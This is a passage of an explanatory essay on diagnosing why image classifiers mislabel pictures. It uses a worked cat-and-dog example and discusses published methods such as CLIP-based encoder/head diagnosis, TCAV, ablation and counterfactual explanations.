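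The objection is persuasive about the definition of representation, since we can establish that D represents dogs' muzzles without first finding a case where it misrepresents one. But an explanation of a wrong label may still need to mention misrepresentation. The map with the correct highways misrepresents the side streets, and a driver who leaves the highway will get lost because of it.

A classifier's encoder can represent a cat correctly, and its head can still output "dog".

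### Encoder errors and head errors

An encoder error is a wrong label caused by encoder features that describe the cat as a dog. In a head error, the features describe a cat well enough, but the head scores them as "dog". Telling the two errors apart requires a second way to read the features, because the head outputs "dog" in both cases.

In the worked example, the striped fur has an activation of 2.0 and the wrinkled muzzle 1.5. Someone could train a second readout on many other photographs. If it subtracts the fur activation from the muzzle activation and outputs "dog" when the result is positive, it outputs "cat" for this photograph, because the result is −0.5. The features therefore contained enough evidence for the right label, and the original head gave the muzzle and the sofa too much weight. If the fur had been 1.0 and the muzzle 2.5, both readouts would have output "dog", and the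 error would more likely have come from the encoder.

The second readout has to do well on other photographs too. For almost any single picture, some set of weights gives the right answer, so if the readout were chosen just to fix one error, nearly every case would be classed as a head error.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used CLIP to provide the second readout. They tested a ResNet18, a small CNN, on RIVAL10, a subset of ImageNet with ten broad classes that include "cat" and "dog". The encoder had learned from the full ImageNet, and the head had then learned the ten classes from 21,000 photographs. For each misclassified image, the method works as follows:

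1. CLIP labels the image directly. If CLIP is wrong, the researchers set the image aside.
2. The ResNet18's encoder turns the image into 512 activations.
3. A map translates these activations into CLIP's own space. The map multiplies them by a matrix and adds a constant, and the researchers had fitted it so that translated activations come close to those that CLIP computes for the same photographs.
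4. CLIP picks the class whose description is most similar to the translated activations.
5. If this gives the right class, the mistake counts as a head error. If not, it counts as an encoder error.

The ResNet18 was 96.73% accurate and mislabelled 163 of the 5,000 test images. CLIP labelled 145 of these correctly. Of those 145, the method attributed 61 mistakes (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head. In one head error, the network labelled a ship "dog" although CLIP classified the translated activations as a ship. In one encoder error, CLIP classified the translated activations of another ship as a frog. The method counted a mistake as an encoder error if both parts were at fault, because fixing the encoder would require changing the head anyway.

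To check the method, the researchers damaged the network by randomising a small number of weights. When the damage was spread over the encoder's convolutional layers, the method found 4,271 encoder errors and 405 head errors. When the damage was in the head, it found 101 encoder errors and 4,571 head errors. This is good evidence that the method can detect large faults in either the encoder or the head.

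A third check, in which the researchers damaged only Residual Block 3 of the encoder, went less well. The method attributed 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the head. When the researchers redrew the boundary so that the block counted as part of the head, the figures became 438 and 3,809. The shift was in the right direction, but with the original boundary the method still attributed 72% of the errors to an undamaged head. Hu and colleagues call this surprising. One possible reason is that the damaged features still contained the right evidence in a form that CLIP's readout could use and the original head could not.

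Some of the 84 head errors may not reflect a faulty head either. The map only multiplies and adds, and CLIP then compares directions, so steps 3 and 4 amount to a second linear head on the same 512 features. The researchers chose the images because the first head had failed on them. A second head that is no better overall would still get some of them right, because its boundary between the classes is in a slightly different place. To measure this effect, one could take the images the second head gets wrong and count how many the first head gets right.

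The encoder errors depend on the quality of the map, which captured about 79% of the variation in CLIP's activations on test images. If the translation loses a detail that separates cats from dogs, the method attributes that loss to the encoder. Hu and colleagues assume that the map is good enough, but they don't report how accurately CLIP labels the translated activations across the whole test set.

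The same map can show which properties the encoder represented. The researchers compared the translated activations with descriptions of 18 concepts, such as "wheels" and "tail", and recorded which concept in each pair matched better. For a truck, "wheels" should match better than "tail". They then compared correctly labelled trucks with 8 trucks that had encoder errors and 14 that had head errors. For the head errors, only two of the 72 comparisons that matter for trucks differed from the correctly labelled trucks by more than 0.2 (20 percentage points). For the encoder errors, ten differed by 0.25 to 0.45, and most of these involved wheels or text.

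These results fit the diagnosis, but they are not independent evidence for it. An image counts as an encoder error only if its translated activations don't look like a truck to CLIP, so we would expect them to look less like things with wheels too. The sample is also very small, at eight images.

For a cat labelled "dog", the informative comparisons would be between "coloured eyes", which the dataset lists for cats but not for dogs, and "long snout" or "floppy ears", which it lists for dogs but not for cats. If "long snout" matched better, the encoder would have represented the cat as having a dog feature. If "coloured eyes" matched clearly better and the label was still "dog", the head would be the first part to check. The paper gives such comparisons only for trucks.

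The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the images. Hu and colleagues also made adversarial images, in which an algorithm tries to cause a wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The strongest attack reduced the ResNet18's accuracy to zero, and the method classed 93% of the resulting mistakes as encoder errors, compared with 42% of mistakes on ordinary images.

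All these figures come from one network and one dataset, and they depend on using CLIP as the judge. The method leaves out the 18 ordinary mistakes where CLIP was also wrong, which may include the most confusing pictures. It is also unsuitable for images that CLIP handles badly. The version of CLIP in the study was only 14.8% accurate when the brightness of the pictures changed, so the method could reveal little about a cat that the network mislabelled because the photograph was too dark.

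## The difference between detecting a feature and relying on it

In a head error, the encoder's features contain good evidence for "cat", but the label is still "dog". So finding a feature inside a network doesn't show that the label depends on it. Nor does finding that the network makes more mistakes on pictures with that feature. A feature can be related to a wrong label in three ways, which people often run together:

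- **Detection:** someone can predict the feature from the network's activations, including on new photographs.
- **Association:** the network's error rate is different for photographs with the feature and photographs without it.
- **Reliance:** the output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays the same.

### One shelter, three features

Suppose an animal shelter runs the classifier from the worked example on 1,000 photographs of cats. The margin for "dog" over "cat" is 2.3 times the muzzle feature, minus 1.3 times the fur feature, plus 0.7 times the sofa feature. The encoder also has a "collar" feature, which the head weights at 0.6 for both classes. Half the cats of every breed wear a collar. All the cats sit on the same sofa, but the shelter always puts its one wrinkle-muzzled breed on a blue blanket. None of the encoder's features responds to blankets.

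| | Detection | Association | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | Yes | No | No |
| Blue blanket | Only through the muzzle | Yes | No |
| Sofa | Untestable, since every picture shows it | Untestable, for the same reason | Yes |

A collar raises both logits by the same amount, so it never affects the margin between them. Nearly all the wrong labels occur in photographs with the blue blanket, but swapping it for a red one would correct none of them. The sofa, however, can change the label. A cat with a fur activation of 2.0 and a muzzle activation of 1.0 has a margin of 0.40 and gets the label "dog", but without the sofa, its margin would be −0.30 and its label "cat". The shelter couldn't discover this from its own photographs because they all include a sofa.

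If a feature is associated with the errors, it can also be detected, at least weakly, from the activations. Every photograph here shows a cat, so the activations alone determine whether the label is wrong. A feature associated with the errors is therefore associated with some pattern in the activations, and that pattern predicts it at least slightly better than guessing.

Whether a network relies on a feature depends on which output is meant. In the original example, removing the sofa lowers the margin from 1.55 to 0.85 but leaves the label as "dog", so the network relies on the sofa for the margin but not for the label.

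### Probes, concept directions and ablation

The usual test of detection is a probe, as in Harding's test for information. A probe for collars would work perfectly on new photographs, even though the head doesn't use collars to choose between "cat" and "dog".

A probe for the blue blanket would also do very well on the shelter's photographs, because it would learn to read the muzzle feature. It would fail on a smooth-muzzled cat on the same blanket. The test photographs therefore need to include cases where the property appears without the things that usually accompany it, and cases where those things appear without the property.

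Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, starts from a probe and adds a question about the rest of the network. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, describe the method, which works as follows for the concept "stripes":

1. Collect pictures that show stripes and pictures that don't.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The direction v at right angles to this boundary is the concept activation vector.
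4. For each picture x of a class k, compute how fast the class's logit rises as the activations move along v:

S(x) = ∇logit(k) · v

5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

A meaningless direction tends to score about 0.5, so users repeat the procedure with different sets of pictures without stripes and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

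The TCAV score records only the sign of the derivative, and only for one class. In the worked example the head is linear, so the derivative along a feature is its weight. Striped fur has a small positive weight for "dog", so it would get a score of 1.0 for that class, although it favours "cat" overall. Taking the derivative of the margin avoids this problem.

Errors in TCAV's probe also carry over to its results. If an analyst fitted a "blue blanket" direction to the shelter's photographs, it would point along the muzzle feature, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that blankets push the network towards "dog".

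Ablation tests reliance more directly. The analyst replaces a feature's activation with zero or with its average over many pictures, runs the remaining layers again and compares the outputs. Setting the muzzle feature to zero changes the margin from 1.55 to −1.90. Setting it to an average of, say, 0.6 changes the margin to −0.52. The label becomes "cat" either way, but the size of the effect depends on the replacement. To ablate a direction v of length one, the analyst subtracts the part of the activations a that lies along it:

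a′ = a − (a · v) v

Ablation can mislead researchers if they have mislabelled the direction they remove. If the "blue blanket" direction actually represents the muzzle, ablating it shows the effect of removing the muzzle. Ablation can also miss a feature the network relies on if another feature can take its place, just as covering one of a cat's ears may not change the label while the other is visible. Researchers can ablate whole pathways through a network as well as single features.

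### Tiger cats labelled "tiger"

*ConceptExplainer* is a program that lets people without AI training explore TCAV results. It finds its own concepts by cutting 50 photographs of each class into pieces, grouping pieces with similar activations, and discarding groups that have no clear influence. The paper demonstrates it on GoogLeNet with an invented user, Michael, who looks at 11 photographs from the class "tiger cat" that the network labelled "tiger".

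Most of the concepts for "tiger cat" lower that class's logit, and the one that lowers it most looks like tiger stripes. The paper says this helps explain why the network labels so many tiger cats "tiger". But Michael notices that all 11 photographs seem to show tigers, which is plausible because Kisel and colleagues found that the class includes tigers. If so, "tiger" would count as wrong only because the dataset labels these photographs "tiger cat", and the network would be right to treat tiger stripes as evidence against "tiger cat".

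The paper also suggests that the stripes had no positive influence because the tigers in mislabelled photographs tend to be small, which makes their stripes hard to detect. This explanation fits badly with the idea that the stripes produced the label. Ablating the stripe direction in the 11 photographs and measuring the margin of "tiger" over "tiger cat" would help decide between the two accounts. Measuring only the influence on the "tiger cat" logit isn't enough, because the stripes may also have affected the "tiger" logit.

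An earlier study, *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), looked for features that go along with the errors of an ordinary ResNet-50. It took these features from a second ResNet-50, which had extra training to resist small malicious changes to its input. Features from such networks are easier to turn into recognisable pictures. For each class, the method selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the ordinary network is wrong. It then looks for a threshold on one of them that separates out a group of photographs with many errors.

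For "tiger cat", it selected feature 544, which Singla and colleagues named "face close up". The ordinary network got 49.7% of the class's training photographs wrong. Among those where feature 544 was below 0.2036, it got 87.5% wrong, and these accounted for 44.6% of all its errors on the class. These figures imply that the group contains about a quarter of the photographs and that the network got about 37% of the rest wrong.

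This is a strong association, but it doesn't show that the network relies on close-up faces. Feature 544 belongs to a different network, and Singla and colleagues say that such features are attributes of the data and not necessarily part of what the inspected network uses. At least three explanations fit the numbers:

- The ordinary network needs a close view of the face to recognise a tiger cat.
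- A cat without a close-up face is usually small or far away, so every kind of evidence is weaker.
- Many of the photographs don't show a domestic cat at all.

The last explanation is worth checking because OpenCLIP labelled 24% of the class's training images "tiger", and the group with weak activations is about that size. If these are largely the same photographs, feature 544 mostly picks out wrong stored labels. To test the first explanation, one could cover the faces in photographs that the network labels correctly, and cover an equal area of the body for comparison.

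The method is still a good way to find candidates for such tests. For 59.6% of ImageNet's classes, it used a single threshold to find a group of images that had an error rate at least ten percentage points above the class average and contained at least a fifth of the class's errors. Singla and colleagues leave people to decide whether a feature is irrelevant to the class or is a real part of it that the network overemphasises, such as a buckle on a purse. Before deciding, people need to know whether the inspected network uses the feature.

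### Descriptions chosen by their effect

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduces FaithTrace, a method that explains a label with short descriptions such as "orange mottled plumage". Older methods choose the description that CLIP scores as most similar to the image's features, which shows that the description fits the picture but not that it affected the label. FaithTrace chooses the description with the largest effect on the class's logit.

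FaithTrace translates the classifier's features z into CLIP's space in the same way as Hu and colleagues did. For each description t, it finds the direction v(t) in which a small change to z most increases the similarity between the translated features and the text. After scaling v(t) to length one, it computes

influence(t) = ∇logit(c) · v(t)

where c is the class the network predicted. This is the same derivative as in TCAV, but the direction comes from a text instead of example pictures, so nobody has to collect pictures for each concept.

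Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks, using the top three descriptions per image. For a ResNet-50, the average influence was 0.069, compared with 0.035 for the best older method. A negative influence means that moving towards a description would lower the logit it was supposed to explain. This happened with 0.7% of FaithTrace's descriptions and 18.3% of the older method's.

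These results are little evidence of whether the explanations are true. All the methods chose from the same list of 130 descriptions per prediction, and FaithTrace chose those with the highest influence, so no other choice could have scored better on influence. The results do show that the older methods often choose descriptions that have a negative influence on the label.

Another measure in the paper moves the features along the chosen direction by 1% to 32% of their length and records the change in a confidence score based on the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival. FaithTrace also did best on this measure. It is more informative because it uses larger changes and a margin, but it still depends on the same directions.

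The network mislabeled one image of a jay as "little blue heron". The older methods' explanations were "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which could describe almost any bird. FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show the birds in wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the background caused the wrong label.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the measurement doesn't establish it. A positive derivative shows that more "wetland" in the features would raise the heron logit, not that wetland features contributed to it in this photograph. In the worked example, the derivative of the "dog" logit along the sofa feature is 0.9 even for a picture with no sofa, where the feature contributes nothing. The list of candidates doesn't establish a contribution either, because 100 of the 130 were generated by a language model given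 only the name of the predicted class. A direct test would be to replace the jay's surroundings with a street or a lawn and see whether the label changes.

### Texture or shape

Researchers have argued for years about whether CNNs recognise objects by texture or by shape, partly because they have tested reliance differently. Geirhos and colleagues made the best-known case for texture in 2019, using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People mostly classified these images by shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet favoured texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticises this experiment.

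Burgert and colleagues object to both the images and the procedure. The supposed texture also carried colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

They also object that favoring one cue when two conflict is different from relying on it. Suppose a network scores each class only by adding 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. If an image has a dog's texture and a cat's shape, "dog" wins by 3 to 2. But in an ordinary photograph of a cat, removing the texture still leaves 2 points for "cat" and none for "dog", so the network still gives the right label.

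Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one property at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of a face. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

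| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The comparison between the two ResNet-50s supports part of this. They have the same architecture, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, so architecture alone can't explain the weakness.

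The claim that local shape matters more than texture is less certain, because the alterations differed in strength. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, and the researchers acknowledge that such artefacts may affect a network independently of shape. Still, a network that relied almost entirely on texture should have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy when the filter removed about half of the texture, and should have been more accurate on the shuffled images, whose pieces kept their texture.

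The results also depend on what the network has to classify. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, the networks trained on medical images tended to rely more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

These averages don't explain any single wrong label. A network that generally relies on local shape may label a photograph of one cat "dog" because of the texture of its fur. Applying the same alterations to that photograph and recording the margin each time would give some evidence of the cause, as long as the animal stays recognisable.

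### Units as reasons for a label

Hornischer and Leitgeb, in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, treat each unit as a reason for or against a statement such as "the image shows a dog". They start with a set of labelled images, each with an equal probability of being the actual one. They then multiply each image's probability by e to the power of the unit's activation on that image, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The strength of the reason is

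strength = ½ · ln(odds of "dog" after the update / odds of "dog" before it)

Suppose there are two dogs and two cats, and a muzzle unit has an activation of 2 for both dogs and 0 for both cats. The odds of "dog" then rise from 1 to about 7.4, and the strength of the reason is 1.0. If one cat has a wrinkled muzzle and an activation of 1.5, the odds rise only to about 2.7, and the strength is 0.50. The unit is still a reason for "dog", but a weaker one. The same unit can also be a reason for several other statements, so this approach suits polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features.

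The formula contains only activations and labels, so it measures detection. A unit could be a strong reason for "dog" even if the head did not use it. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore tested reliance separately, on a small CNN that classifies handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and set each to its average minus three times its current activation. The label changed in every case for nine of the ten digits.

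Changing a label is fairly easy, as they point out, and such a large change to the network might do so whichever units it affected. Making the network give a chosen digit is a better test. They took images of other digits and altered the 20 units that counted most strongly for the chosen digit. For seven of the ten digits, the network then gave the chosen digit about 60% of the time. Repeating this with 20 randomly chosen units would show how much of the effect depends on which units are altered.

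### Making the link explicit

Engineers can also build a classifier that determines the label from features named from the start. A concept bottleneck model first scores the image for concepts such as "pointy-eared", and a simple classifier then computes the label from those scores alone. Because this second classifier is simple, people can work out exactly how the label depends on each score.

In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that labels images from concept scores. CLIP computes each score as the similarity between the image and the concept's name. They trained the classifier only on black cats and white cars, then tested it on a white cat, which it labelled "car". Slightly lowering the score for "White" changed the label to "cat", so the label relied on that score.

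A concept's score can affect the label even if the concept is absent from the picture. For a correctly labelled photograph of a person, some of the explanations listed "landing gear" and "windshield". Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that these scores still help the classifier. A low score for "windshield", for example, could count against "car".

Explicit links between concepts and labels can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, the CLIP-QDA classifier reached 60%, compared with 80% for a ResNet-50 and 85% for a large vision transformer. Another CLIP-based bottleneck reached 81%, so the loss depends on the design. Somebody also has to choose the concepts, and the ImageNet version used 5,000. Earlier bottleneck models needed people to mark the concepts in every training image, but CLIP makes this unnecessary.

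The explicit part begins only at the concept scores. CLIP computes the score for "White" from the whole photograph, so a pale wall could raise it, just as pale fur could. Lowering only that score is also different from showing the classifier a black cat, because changing the cat's colour could alter many other scores too.

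## What would have had to differ for the label to be "cat"

A counterfactual for an image classifier is an altered picture, or an altered set of features, to which the same network gives a different label. Kazmierczak and colleagues produced one by lowering the score for "White" until the label changed from "car" to "cat". For a cat labelled "dog", the useful counterfactuals are those the network labels "cat".

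Many AI researchers think a good counterfactual should change as little as possible. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, connect this view to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactuals using the closest possible world in which things went differently. Deciding which world is closest requires a measure of distance, and different measures give different counterfactuals.

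### Several ways to flip one label

In the worked example, the label becomes "cat" when the margin, 2.3 × muzzle − 1.3 × fur + 0.7 × sofa, falls below zero.

| Muzzle | Fur | Sofa | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.55 | Dog (the original picture) |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.85 | Dog |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.90 | Cat |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.06 | Cat |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | −0.01 | Cat |
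| 1.1 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.07 | Cat |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.8 | −0.13 | Cat |

Several different changes would have made the label "cat". If only one feature changes, the muzzle value has to fall below 0.83 or the fur value has to rise above 3.19. Removing the sofa isn't enough on its own, but without it the muzzle value only has to fall below 1.13.

Asking for the smallest change still leaves more than one answer, because the result depends on how we measure size. If we add up the sizes of the changes to all the features, the smallest change lowers the muzzle by 0.67 and leaves the rest alone. If we use straight-line distance, it lowers the muzzle by 0.48, raises the fur by 0.27 and lowers the sofa by 0.15. The first is easier to put into words, but nothing about the network makes it more correct than the second.

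### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A feature is necessary for a label if removing only that feature changes the label. It is sufficient if keeping it guarantees the label, whichever other features we remove.

The muzzle is necessary for "dog" in the worked example, since the margin drops to −1.90 without it. It is also sufficient, because the label stays "dog" with or without the fur and sofa. The margin is 1.55 with both, 0.85 without the sofa, 4.15 without the fur and 3.45 without either. The sofa is neither necessary nor sufficient.

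A feature often has only one of these two properties. The other cat from the shelter, with a muzzle activation of 1.0, has a margin of 0.40. Removing either the muzzle or the sofa changes its label to "cat", so both are necessary. Neither is sufficient alone, because the fur outweighs each of them, but together they are. In other cases, either of two ears is sufficient for a label, so neither is necessary.

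Whether the muzzle is sufficient for "dog" also depends on which alternatives we consider. It guarantees "dog" if the fur can only be absent or present at 2.0. If the fur could rise to 4.0, the margin would be −1.05 and the label would be "cat".

### Removing parts of the picture

The simplest way to look for counterfactuals in a real photograph is to cover parts of it until the label changes. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, developed a method for this called SEDC, and a version called SEDC-T that aims for a chosen label. For a cat labelled "dog", SEDC-T works like this:

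1. A program divides the photograph into segments, which are regions of similar colour.
2. It replaces each segment in turn, for example with the average colour of the picture, and runs the network on the result.
3. It keeps the replacement that most improves the score for "cat" relative to "dog", then tries adding each of the remaining segments to it.
4. It stops when the label is "cat". The replaced segments are the explanation.

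The explanation should be irreducible, meaning that replacing only some of its segments would not change the label. The search doesn't guarantee this for a neural network. When Vermeire and Martens checked 100 explanations for photographs of cats, 96 were irreducible and two were not. The other two had too many segments to check in the time allowed.

Finding the segments whose removal changes a label differs from ranking segments by importance, because the segments that support a label strongly are often not the ones that decide it. For each of the same photographs, the researchers removed as many of the top-ranked segments from LIME or SHAP as SEDC had needed to change the label. The label changed in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP.

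Vermeire and Martens then applied SEDC-T to 30 photographs of tigers that MobileNet V2, a small CNN, had labelled "tiger cat". In 29 of them it found segments whose removal changed the label to "tiger". In the examples they show, these segments lie on the tiger's head and fur, not in the background. They conclude that the network has trouble telling these parts from those of a tiger cat. But Kisel and colleagues found tigers among ImageNet's "tiger cat" images, so the network may have learned to call some tigers "tiger cat", and SEDC-T could find the same segments in that case too.

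In a larger test on 2,121 misclassified images from 20 classes, SEDC-T reached the correct label within 15 seconds for 86%. For one beacon labelled "missile", the decisive segment was a patch of cloud that looked like an exhaust plume.

SEDC-T often failed on pictures of a computer mouse labelled "desk" or "desktop computer", and these pictures always contained both the mouse and the object named by the label. In one of them, the label still wasn't "mouse" after the program had removed everything except the mouse. Careful people would accept many of these labels as correct, so in those cases there was no real mistake for the method to explain.

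The 86% is hard to interpret without a comparison. A search that can cover any part of a picture may be able to produce many labels, including wrong ones. Vermeire and Martens could have measured how often SEDC-T reaches an arbitrary wrong class with the same number of segments. If it did so nearly as often, reaching the right class would be weak evidence about the cause of the error.

The explanation may also depend on the filler, just as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline. The researchers tried several fillers and several ways of dividing up a picture of a chihuahua. The explanation always included the dog's nose, which is reassuring, but they tested this on only one picture.

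### Borrowing parts from another picture

Removing segments can take away evidence for "dog" but can't add evidence for "cat" that the photograph lacks. In the worked example, this method could therefore find the muzzle but not the rise in the fur feature.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, add evidence by copying it from a second picture. They take one image that the network labels "dog" and another that it labels "cat", and run both through the convolutional layers. In the network they used for birds, this produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells for each image, with 512 activations in every cell. The edited features are

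f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here f(I) and f(I′) are the two grids. P rearranges the cells of the second grid, so the program can copy a cell to a different position. The list a contains a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, and ∘ applies these choices cell by cell. The program tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single replacements, keeps the one that most raises the probability of "cat", and repeats until the label changes.

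Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 200 species of bird. Changing the label took an average of 5.3 replacements when the other species was similar, and 7.4 when they chose it at random. The network had mislabelled one red-winged blackbird as a "bronzed cowbird". The red spot on the bird's wing was hard to see, and the program copied over a red spot from another blackbird. This suggests that the network gave the wrong label because evidence for the right one was missing. SEDC-T could not have found this cause.

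The explanation depends mostly on the foil, as it should, and less on which picture of it is used. The first replacement was in the same cell of the original 78% of the time with different pictures of the same species, and 42% of the time with different species. Some of the replacements are hard to interpret. In one, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. Also, because the program edits the activations, there may be no photograph that would produce the edited grid.

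To test whether counterfactual explanations can teach people, Goyal and colleagues asked 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of bird species apart. During training, students who chose the wrong species saw different kinds of feedback. On the later test, average accuracy was 78.8% for students who had seen counterfactual explanations, 74.3% for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% for those who had received feedback without an explanation. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%, both below the usual 95%. Delaney and colleagues estimate that such a study needs more than 100 participants and call this study's results indicative at best.

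*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) describes a similar method designed for misclassified images, which uses 20 correctly classified pictures instead of one. To choose which part of the misclassified image to change, the program weakens the activations around each position and records how far the network's prediction falls. It then replaces the most influential position with one from the correctly classified pictures that is similar and favours the right label, and repeats this until the label is correct.

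The program then compares the activations before and after the change. One map shows where activations fell, weighted by how much each position had contributed to the original prediction. Another shows where they rose, weighted by each position's contribution after the change. For a cactus wren that the network had labelled "Geococcyx" (a roadrunner), the first map highlighted the head and the second the feet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head led the network to "Geococcyx" and that the feet are the deciding evidence for "cactus wren".

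They describe the contributions as approximate Shapley values, but weakening one position at a time is closer to occlusion and, like occlusion, can miss duplicate evidence. The method did better than most others on tests that add or remove the highlighted pixels and track the class score. Those tests measure whether the regions matter to the network's score for a class, not whether the head caused this particular error.

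### Generating a new picture

Another group of methods edits the whole picture with an image generator. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a generator using the classifier's outputs, so that the generator learns to control properties the classifier responds to. StylEx then searches for the controls that change the classifier's output most. One demonstration used a cat-and-dog classifier. For a cat labelled "dog", the result might be a series of pictures in which only the muzzle changes. Newer methods often use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps.

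Generated pictures usually look more natural than pictures with grey patches, and they can show changes in shape that patches can't. But the generator is a second network, and it may change two properties together because they usually occur together in its training data. The picture then doesn't show which of them changed the label.

A method for generating counterfactuals can also fail to produce one. Delaney and colleagues describe a method called Revise, which compresses the image into a short list of numbers and adjusts these until a decoder turns them into a picture with the desired label. An earlier study found that Revise failed on 22% of handwritten digits. In tests by Delaney and colleagues, it also failed on many quick sketches, some of which were unfinished.

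### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for necessary and sufficient evidence among named concepts instead of regions. They define two types of explanation:

- An **abductive explanation** is a set of concepts that is sufficient for the label, with no concept to spare. As long as the network's features keep these concepts, the label stays the same whichever others the researchers erase.
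- A **contrastive explanation** is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the label, again with no concept to spare.

In the worked example, the muzzle is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one. For the other shelter cat, the muzzle and sofa together form the abductive explanation, and each alone is a contrastive one. The contrastive definition only requires a different label, so with more than two classes, erasing a concept could turn "dog" into "frog", which wouldn't explain why the label wasn't "cat".

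The researchers find the concepts by translating the network's features into CLIP's space, as Hu and colleagues did, and using CLIP's text encoder to find a direction for each concept. One of their procedures erases a concept by changing the features as little as possible while setting their component along that concept's direction to zero and keeping the components along the other concepts. The researchers then use a second translation to convert the result back and pass it to the network's own head.

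A single image can have hundreds or thousands of these explanations. One search covered trucks that a ResNet18 had mislabelled and considered only sets of at most two concepts from a vocabulary of 300. It found an average of 614 abductive and 401 contrastive explanations per image. For satellite pictures of lakes that another network had labelled "pasture", a different search found more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image. Someone who saw only one of these explanations could take it to be the reason for the label.

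Canizales and colleagues therefore look for explanations that many images share. In each of the four groups of images they discuss in detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image with the erasure procedure that worked best for that group. Short explanations covered more images than long ones. Needing so few explanations is less impressive when every image has hundreds of them, since some are bound to overlap. But single explanations covered a much smaller share of the images when the researchers mixed several groups, so the shared explanations seem to reflect something specific to each group.

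Some of the most widely shared explanations contain odd concepts. One explanation for why CLIP labelled satellite pictures of water "forest" consisted of "smoke", "rat" and "duck". The network may respond to something that CLIP's text encoder places near these words, or the erasure may have changed more than the named concepts.

The abductive explanations also rely on a shortcut. Checking every combination of 300 concepts is impossible, so the program keeps the proposed set, erases all other concepts at once and checks whether the label stays the same. This is valid only if restoring an erased concept never changes the original label to a different one.

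The worked example breaks this rule. If we keep only the sofa, the margin is 0.70 and the label is "dog", so the sofa would count as sufficient under the shortcut. Restoring the fur lowers the margin to −1.90 and changes the label to "cat". The same problem could occur with any picture that has strong evidence for the right label, as many misclassified pictures do.

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The label stayed the same in 65% of the checks for the mislabelled trucks, 53% for rivers labelled "annual crop", and 99% for the lakes labelled "pasture". So for some errors, a set that the program reports as sufficient is often not sufficient. The contrastive explanations don't have this problem. The researchers prove that the quick check gives the right answer for them without the assumption.

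### Changes that nobody can see

A more direct way to find a small change is to search among the pixels themselves. The method that Delaney and colleagues call Min-Edit looks for a new image I′ that minimises

(b(I′) − p)² + λ · ‖I − I′‖₁

where b(I′) is the network's probability for the desired label and p is the probability we want it to reach. The second term adds up the changes to all pixel values, and λ sets how much they count. The result is often a picture that looks the same as the original.

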